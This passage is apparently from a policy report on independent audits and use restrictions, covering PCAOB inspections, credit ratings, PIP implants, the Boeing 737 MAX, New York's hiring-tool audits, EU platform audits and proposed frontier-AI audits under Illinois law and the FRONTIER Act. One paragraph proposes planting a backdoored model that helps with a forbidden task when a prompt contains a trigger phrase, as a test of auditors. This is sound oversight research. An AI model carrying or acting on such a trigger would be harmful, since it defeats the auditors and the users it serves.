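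The inspectors also need to be independent. PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, in 20% in 2024 and in only 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the last drop at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have continued to improve, but the SEC had also cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one member of its board, and the post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. There is no direct evidence of this, and because the law keeps the process confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the audits or the inspections changed.

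### Who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in the 1970s the large agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so researchers can compare the two agencies' grades for the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P began to charge them too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category, worth about $51,000 a year in interest to the borrower in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds where it had more to gain or the borrower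 had more reason to want a better grade, which is hard to explain by a general change in S&P's methods.

Higher grades can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because borrowers share more information with an agency they have hired. If so, the higher grades after 1974 might have corrected grades that were too low. Both findings can be partly true, because an agency can know more about its clients and still favour the ones that pay most.

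Making investors pay again would not necessarily solve the problem. US life insurers hold many bonds with "private letter ratings", which only the paying investor sees. An insurer must hold less capital against a bond with a higher grade, so it profits from a generous rating. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, found that these bonds defaulted more often than bonds with the same public grade. The difference equalled about one notch on the rating scale (such as from A to A-minus), and three notches among the supposedly safer "investment-grade" bonds. Insurers held $478 billion of privately rated investments in 2025, about ten times as much as before regulators proposed new capital rules in 2017. The insurers that stood to lose most from the new rules increased their use of private ratings most.

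Researchers at Columbia University similarly found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to run into trouble as public ones with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often, according to Institutional Investor's *Study Says Life Insurers May Need $4.5B More Capital*. KBRA challenged the research in *Private Credit*, but as a rating agency it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

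The important question is therefore whether the payer wants a true answer. If employers paid for the CV tool's audit instead of the vendor, they might still prefer a lenient auditor, because a clean report could help them defend against a discrimination claim.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its technical file. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. In 2012, an expert group convened by England's National Health Service found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

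The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that PIP chose and paid to assess the implants' design file and PIP's quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

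TÜV Rheinland did not examine the gel, but PIP deceived it, and the courts have not found that it knew about the fraud and lied. The patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not buying the approved gel. A laboratory test of one implant could have shown this more directly.

The courts disagreed about how closely a notified body had to check manufacturers. The Court of Justice held that the EU rules of the time imposed no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted in another PIP case that notified bodies could in principle be liable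 to patients. In France, the highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

The legal standard was therefore part of the problem, because an auditor could follow the normal procedure and still have almost no chance of catching a manufacturer that prepared for its visits. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, a notified body must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test a sample of products while there. PIP used the industrial gel for about a decade, so it would have had a minimum of about two such visits. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so the reform addresses the failure to inspect products much more than the conflict of interest.

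### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, a flight control program that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots on the first flight had never heard of it because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

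The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries and decides on their promotions. This is a stronger conflict of interest than in an ordinary audit, because an audit firm that loses a client has others. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a US House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes.

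In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Boeing said they had concealed that MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, had been extended to act at low speeds as well. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Its admission is not a court's finding against either man, and a jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

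The FAA also did not look closely enough. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. One of Boeing's authorised employees had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House committee found that concerns like this did not reach the FAA.

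In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, explained how Boeing had tested whether pilots could handle an MCAS malfunction. Boeing's test pilots sat in a simulator while the aircraft's tail moved as if MCAS had activated by mistake, and they coped. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the mistake. In a real flight, that failure also set off several other alarms, and the crews had to work out what was wrong while they were all sounding. An honest and careful auditor could have watched the test, confirmed that the pilots passed and approved the aircraft.

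Using the FAA's own staff would have removed the conflict of interest, but would not by itself have produced a better test. A 2020 law addressed both problems. It gave the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may act on the agency's behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical systems until FAA staff have reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

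### Rechecks when the harm has never occurred

Rechecks made the Gujarat reform possible because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe a few days later. Suppose an auditor gains b from a false report, faces a probability r of a recheck and loses L if somebody exposes the lie. Let d be the probability that a recheck exposes it. Lying then pays whenever

b > r × d × L.

In Gujarat, the chance of a second measurement (r) was 0.2. If that measurement was almost certain to reveal an invented reading, a loss of about five times what the auditor gained by inventing it would have been enough to make honesty the better choice.

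Suppose an auditor reports that a frontier model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. A second team can question the reasoning, but it can't measure the probability, and a year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the estimate was right. That makes d close to zero, so even a very large penalty would do little to discourage the auditor from giving the answer that suits the firm.

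Most of what a safety auditor reports is easier to check than the overall probability of disaster. The auditor may report that the developer ran the tests it describes, that the model refuses certain requests for help with weapons, or that nobody can copy the model without approval from two people. Without waiting for a catastrophe, a second team can run the tests again, make the same requests or try to copy the model with one approval. The PIP fraud was also detectable without a ruptured implant, because the gel was chemically wrong from the day the company made it. Regulators can therefore use rechecks to discourage auditors from lying about a developer's safeguards, even if they can't recheck the probability of disaster.

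Where no reliable second measurement exists, a regulator can plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by David Rahman that proposes having the regulator secretly change something at random and pay the monitor for noticing. Airport security agencies similarly send staff through checkpoints with dummy weapons. To catch AI auditors that skip the work, a developer could secretly prepare a copy of a model that helps with a forbidden task when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the regulator could count how many auditors find it.

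The regulator can plant only the kinds of fault it has already imagined, so an auditor that finds every planted fault may still miss a danger nobody has thought of. Auditors may also learn to recognise planted faults and search only for those, much as KPMG's staff improved the files they knew inspectors would read.

Rechecks have a similar weakness when the second team uses the first team's method. Using the same method helped in Gujarat, because comparing the colleges' results with the auditors' was fair only if both measured the same thing. But a second team that repeated Boeing's simulator test would have got the same result as Boeing.

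## Audits of AI systems and developers

A second auditor can check an audit most easily when the harm can be measured numerically, as bias in hiring tools can. In 2023, New York City became the first government to require audits for such bias. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, whose algorithms can affect individual users and public debate. Audits aimed at catastrophic harm are newer, and Illinois will require them from 2028. A bill in the US Congress would have outsiders judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

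### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties fall on employers and employment agencies rather than vendors, so each customer of a screening tool in the city would need an audit. Customers can share one if they contribute their own data to it.

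The audit is mostly arithmetic. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the city's rules, sets out the central measure, called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the 80% threshold in US guidance on discrimination. The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

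Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader groups. In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. Only 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American women, and if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but it would remove the example's only ratio below 0.8.

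A tool that only scores applicants, like the CV tool, needs a different calculation. The auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scores above it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, it is selecting women at a quarter of the rate for men. An auditor may do more than the minimum calculation but is not required to.

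The law also has no pass mark. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law does not require employers to take any specific action based on the audit results, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can therefore comply with Local Law 144. The bias audit is neither a compliance audit nor an adequacy audit, because the auditor reports a measurement and does not have to judge whether the tool is acceptable.

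Employers also have a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and work experience 30% each, needs an audit. If it instead gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, it doesn't need one, even though the tool is the same.

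#### What employers posted

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what job applicants could find a few months after enforcement began. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices, including 11 that had posted both. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for less skilled jobs.

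The other 373 employers posted no audit, but they had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful or a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

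Only nine of the 386 posted impact ratios fell below 0.8, the threshold under the 80% rule. But in a companion study, auditors said many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate that rule. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The posted results are therefore probably more favorable than is typical, though nobody knows how many reports employers have kept private.

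Employers have a good reason to keep a bad report private, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence. An employer that doesn't post the report risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which could be much less than the cost of a discrimination case. The researchers could not establish whether the law had reduced discrimination, because they did not know which employers used the tools or what the unpublished audits showed.

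#### How the city checked

In a December 2025 audit, New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting.

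DCWP has not confirmed the 17 possible violations. The review covered only companies that had published an audit, so it could not measure how many others should have published one. Complaints from applicants were unlikely to fill that gap, because three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the 17. The agency may soon be able to do more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, and that the agency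 has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

### Large platforms in the EU

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that critics have often questioned whether online platforms disclose complete information about themselves, and have called for outside checks. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

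Auditors check some narrow duties, such as confirming receipt of a report about illegal content. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader and require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. Many of these harms are more serious than the everyday unfairness of a hiring tool but less serious than a catastrophe, because they can affect a whole society without a single disastrous event.

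The overall results look stricter than the results on individual duties, because a service can receive a negative overall opinion after failing one duty and passing dozens. In the first round, published in late 2024, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services without a negative conclusion. In the second round, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient, and the totals don't show which.

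Auditors were much less critical of how platforms handled systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that only the social network X received a negative opinion on Articles 34 and 35. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a response. They rarely asked whether the platform had found the right risks or done enough about them.

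For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. None concluded that the platform should have assessed a particular feature, which would have required the auditor to decide what counts as critical.

#### Criteria and tests

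Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, blames much of this on the auditors' criteria. The accounting firm EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. Where the law was vague, EY's report on Facebook quoted the company's own definitions. Facebook took "timely" handling of a complaint to mean within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content to mean at least seven violations in a year. These definitions may be reasonable, but EY never said whether it thought they were.

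Auditors also did little testing. Platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them, and campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting on after users chose it. EY did not raise the problem, although a short trial of the apps could have revealed it. EY also gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms in its audit of the platform. It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, but that risk is a reason to test them.

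#### Duties under investigation

Some auditors gave no opinion on the duties that mattered most. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Auditors of Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress also withheld opinions on systemic risks. Their industry group had recommended withholding opinions in many such cases, and Albert suspects that auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

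Article 37 allows for gaps in an audit but requires the report to explain why the auditor was "unable to audit" something, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Holznagel argues, however, that an investigation does not make an audit impossible, and notes that Facebook had cooperated fully with EY. An auditor can always base its opinion on the evidence it has and say that other evidence may exist.

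X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave the company negative opinions on systemic risks despite a Commission investigation, and described basic gaps in its assessments. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the new report was less critical.

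The European Union's rules for these audits describe them as one source of information among several, so the Commission can act even when an audit is weak. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, based on its own findings.

The rules also require auditors to examine whether a platform's measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which calls for an adequacy audit, but most auditors did something closer to a compliance audit. Lawmakers can therefore require an adequacy audit and still not get one if the auditor has no benchmark and faces more trouble for a harsh opinion than for a cautious one.

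### Frontier developers in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the act's other duties, such as registration. Cooley, a law firm, incorrectly gives the 2028 date for the whole act.

The auditor must assess compliance and internal controls, and describe any material deviations from the act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A developer therefore can't lawfully hide a bad report, as some New York employers seem to have done.

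The act requires developers to write and follow a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds. Suppose two developers test how much their models help novices with a step in making a pathogen. One adds safeguards if the model raises the success rate by a tenth, and the other only if it doubles the rate. If both models raise the rate by half, only the first developer has to add safeguards. Both can pass the audit, because each followed its own framework.

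A compliance audit like this is still useful because an auditor who reads the records could discover that a developer skipped a promised test to release a model sooner. Cooley warns clients that regulators could also use the reports to find weaknesses, and that the reports could become evidence in lawsuits. Developers, who choose their auditors, will therefore have a strong interest in how those auditors word their findings.

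### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925 (the FRONTIER Act), would require both kinds of audit nationwide. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee in early September. A broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had become public on 4 June. That draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).

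The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a yearly compliance audit of every "large frontier developer". A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover many well-funded laboratories with modest sales that the state laws' $500 million revenue test misses.

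The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. But the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer would have less freedom to write an undemanding one.

#### How verification would work

"Very large" developers would also need an adequacy audit. These are developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess AI developers. A licence applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

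The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

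These powers would make the IVO's opinion matter much more than a bias audit in New York. A developer could not keep an unfavourable report from the government, and a serious finding could lead to a model being taken off the market within days.

#### What would count as acceptable

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would cause, the risk is acceptable when

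B > p × H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an expected benefit of $100 billion and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm is $80 billion, which is less than the benefit, so the model passes. Now suppose that a $10 million safeguard would cut the probability to 2% and the expected harm to $40 billion. The developer should buy it, but the definition does not require this, because the model passes without it. British safety law would require the safeguard under the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule.

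The test also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. One IVO could honestly estimate it at 1%, which makes the expected harm $20 billion, and the model would pass easily. If another honestly estimated it at 10%, the expected harm would be $200 billion and the same model would fail. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for assessments, including how to estimate the probability and what to do when estimates differ widely.

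#### The verifiers' incentives

The developer would choose its IVO, so an IVO could still lose business by being strict. Two provisions in the bill counter this incentive to be lenient. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

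Lawsuits would add almost nothing to these incentives. The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity goes further than the good-faith protection that Brundage and colleagues suggest, because it would also cover a careless auditor. The government's own checks would then be the main reason for an IVO to be thorough.

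### How far an auditor has to trust the developer

Even an honest independent verification organization may lack the evidence to assess a developer accurately. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and publicly available products. An outsider can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon and record its answers, but can't see how the developer protects the model from theft or how its staff use a more powerful model internally.

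Some developers give assessors more access, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence what the assessor examines and when, and what it may publish. Readers can't tell whether an assessor softened or left out a bad result. An assessment can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

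Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and matches the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on what the developer provides.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the company as a whole, so the auditor depends less on the developer's statements.
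- AAL-3 would require the auditor to take still less for granted, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, which is also not yet feasible, would involve continuous verification strong enough to rule out significant deception by the developer.

The difference matters if a developer has something to hide. An auditor at the lowest level might find a model safe but be unable to confirm that customers receive the same version. PIP similarly deceived its notified body by hiding the industrial gel before each visit.

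Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs could probably provide something like AAL-2 assurance, because they would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine the developer's governance as well as its models. However, they could not rule out deception by a determined developer.

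The proposed audits would cover catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and the theft of models, and also harms such as false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor with deep access to a company could examine all of these, although each would need its own tests and experts.

### Whether standards must come first

Several state bills would regulate AI auditors. California's SB 813 concerns standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and an early version would have given some protection from injury lawsuits to developers that passed verification. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report their misconduct. Virginia lawmakers considered IVOs in HB 797.

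The California Chamber of Commerce objects that there are no standards for such audits. Without them, an audit means little, because two competent auditors can apply different criteria and reach opposite conclusions. A company could also spend a great deal on an audit and later learn that regulators expected something else. The EU's experience supports the Chamber's point, since auditors who lacked benchmarks for systemic risk mostly checked documents instead.

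Supporters of IVOs reply that complete standards would take too long to develop. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write perfect rules and fix them in law. It prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach, in which the law sets one public goal and licensed verifiers compete to develop better ways of testing whether it is met.

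Competition between independent verification organizations (IVOs) could improve the tests, but it could also reward leniency. A developer choosing between two licensed IVOs may prefer the one whose methods detect fewer problems, just as a borrower may prefer the rating agency that gives higher ratings. The government would need to compare the IVOs' methods regularly and withdraw approval from weak IVOs. It could, for example, have several IVOs assess the same model.

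The Chamber's objection also combines two separate problems. New York City has a detailed method for measuring bias but has not set a pass mark. The FRONTIER Act does set one, but there is no agreed method for measuring the risk. New York could solve its problem by choosing a number, but developing a way to measure the risk requires research, and auditors may learn some of what they need only by attempting early audits and publishing their methods.

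Auditors can do useful work before there are agreed standards. When FTI assessed whether X's terms and conditions were clear, it used readability tests and stated its benchmark. Readers could disagree with the benchmark, but they knew what the conclusion meant. An auditor of a frontier model could similarly report which attacks it tried on the model's safeguards and how many succeeded, even if nobody has yet agreed how many successes are too many.

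### Safeguards against lenient auditors

None of these laws or bills includes the full set of safeguards that reduced false reports in Gujarat. The table compares the laws and bills and lists the FRONTIER Act's two audits separately.

| | Kind of audit | Someone else assigns the auditor | A central fund pays | Routine random rechecks | Extra pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Neither: a measurement with no pass mark | No | No | No | No |
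| EU Digital Services Act | Adequacy in part, but mostly compliance in practice | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois | Compliance | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Compliance | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Adequacy | No | No | No, but the government can order a repeat | No, but bad work can cost the licence |

These laws do contain weaker protections. New York City's law, Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits all prohibit auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit. The Illinois and FRONTIER Act rules also ban fees that depend on the result. These protections may not be enough, since Gujarat's old system had safeguards too.

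New York City could adopt the Gujarat system fairly easily. Employers could pay a standard fee into a fund, and the city could assign auditors at random from an approved list. It could then have a second auditor repeat the calculation for one dataset in five. The two results should match exactly, so any difference would indicate an error or a disagreement about which applicants to count. Repeating the calculation would not catch an employer that had supplied incomplete records, so the city would also need to inspect some of the records themselves.

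The system would need more changes for frontier developers. If five developers each received two IVO reports a year, rechecking one in five would mean only two second audits, and with so few IVOs the second team might be easy to predict. A regulator could instead choose tests at random from every report and have another team repeat them on the same version of the model. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and some may have worked for the developer before. But a central fund would be practical even with five developers, and New York State already charges developers for the cost of running its register.

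## Use restrictions in product safety, finance and AI

Registration and audits give officials and customers information about a product, but they usually leave the firm free to sell it to anyone for any purpose. A use restriction can limit what the product is used for, who uses it, the conditions of supply or how much of it people use. Regulators have tried all four kinds of limit with pesticides, medicines and risky investments.

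| Limit on | Example | What inspectors can check | What they can't easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | In the 1990s, US farmers could spray methyl parathion, an insecticide, only on crops in open fields | The sale | Where the buyer sprayed it |
| User | Only certified applicators may spray dicamba, a weedkiller, over growing crops | The applicator's certificate | Which farm caused damage next door |
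| User | EU firms may not sell binary options, a kind of bet on prices, to retail clients | The firm's client records | Purchases from firms abroad |
| Conditions of supply | US pharmacies may give isotretinoin, an acne drug, to patients who can become pregnant only after a negative pregnancy test | The test result and the prescription | Contraception at home |
| Amount | EU brokers may let retail clients hold currency positions worth at most 30 times their deposit | Account records | Accounts with brokers abroad |

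### Pesticides for certified applicators

In the United States, only certified applicators may buy some dangerous pesticides, and other people may use them only under an applicator's direct supervision. The states train and certify the applicators.

Methyl parathion, now illegal to use in the United States, became a restricted pesticide in 1978. Sunlight and water break it down outdoors, but indoors it can last for years. This makes it more dangerous in a house, but also attractive to anyone who wants a cheap way to kill cockroaches without respraying. In the 1990s, people spraying it indoors contaminated more than 200 homes in Ohio and, according to ATSDR, the federal agency for toxic substances, more than 1,100 in Jackson County, Mississippi. Many residents suffered extreme nausea and vomiting. Officials moved about 4,000 people out of their homes during the clean-up.

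The Environmental Protection Agency's notice *Illegal Indoor Use of Methyl Parathion* (1997) reports that at least one of the Mississippi sprayers held a valid applicator's card. The card allowed its holder to buy the pesticide but to use it only on farmland. A shopkeeper could therefore check the card and sell the pesticide lawfully without knowing that it would be sprayed inside a home.

Penalties were small compared with the damage. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of Controls Over Emergency Removal Actions at Methyl Parathion Sites* (1997) puts the clean-up cost in Ohio at about $18.5 million, with another $59 million committed in Mississippi, Louisiana and Illinois by September 1997. Federal law allowed a criminal fine of up to $25,000 and a year in prison. Ohio punished its sprayer more severely, with three to five years in prison, but no sprayer could have paid for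 the clean-up, which makes this a small-scale example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

The EPA's remedy changed the product and how shops sold it. Under a December 1996 agreement, manufacturers recalled unopened containers and added a strong smell to the pesticide. They also switched to tamper-resistant containers that need special equipment to open, and shops had to record who bought each one. The EPA expected these changes to make illegal use much harder. This is plausible because few people would want the smell in their home and investigators could trace a container to its buyer.

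Certifying users does even less when a product can harm others even in trained hands. Farmers spray the herbicide dicamba over soybeans and cotton genetically engineered to survive it, but it can drift onto neighbouring fields and damage other crops. In 2018 the EPA limited this spraying to certified applicators, excluding workers under their supervision. In October 2020 it added cutoff dates for spraying and, in some counties, wider buffers around the sprayed area.

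The EPA (2021) nevertheless received about 3,500 reports of damage from the next growing season, with more than a million acres of soybeans allegedly affected. It found little change from earlier years in the number or severity of incidents. The agency had estimated that only one incident in 25 was reported, which would imply nearly 90,000 incidents. Certification was compulsory both before and after the 2020 measures, so comparing the years can't show how much damage certification prevented, but it clearly did not prevent large-scale damage.

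Federal courts cancelled dicamba's approval for this use in 2020 and again in 2024, according to EPA's *Dicamba*. The EPA approved it again in February 2026, keeping the certification rule but lowering the permitted amounts and banning spraying when the forecast is 95°F (35°C) or higher. The new limits address the cause of the damage, because dicamba evaporates more readily in hot weather, whoever sprays it.

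### A medicine with conditions

Isotretinoin treats severe acne effectively but causes serious birth defects if taken during pregnancy. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (Abroms, Maibach and colleagues, 2006) describes how US controls on the drug became stricter in four stages.

When the drug went on sale in 1982, its manufacturer, Roche, relied on printed warnings. Under a programme that began in 1988, doctors were supposed to obtain a signed consent form, a pregnancy test and a choice of two contraceptives before prescribing it, but nobody enforced this. In a survey sponsored by Roche, 99% of female patients remembered being told to avoid pregnancy, yet 36% had not had a pregnancy test before treatment. A third programme, SMART, began in 2002 and required a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that the patient qualified. Nobody checked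 whether doctors used the stickers correctly, and 34% of women at risk of pregnancy did not have both of the required tests.

The fourth programme, iPLEDGE, has controlled the drug's supply since March 2006. Doctors, patients, pharmacies and wholesalers must all register. The original rules required patients who could become pregnant to have a negative laboratory pregnancy test each month. The doctor and the patient also had to enter the patient's contraceptives separately in a database, and their entries for the main method had to match. The system gave the pharmacist an authorisation number for up to 30 days' supply only after these requirements were met. The patient then had to collect the drug within seven days of the test.

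This is much stricter than a yellow sticker, but the evidence that it prevented more pregnancies is weak. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) examined 9,912 courses of treatment at a large Californian health provider. The rate of pregnancies exposed to the drug fell from 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART to 2.67 under iPLEDGE. Because there were only 29 such pregnancies in total, the results are compatible with anything from a 64% fall in risk to a 61% rise.

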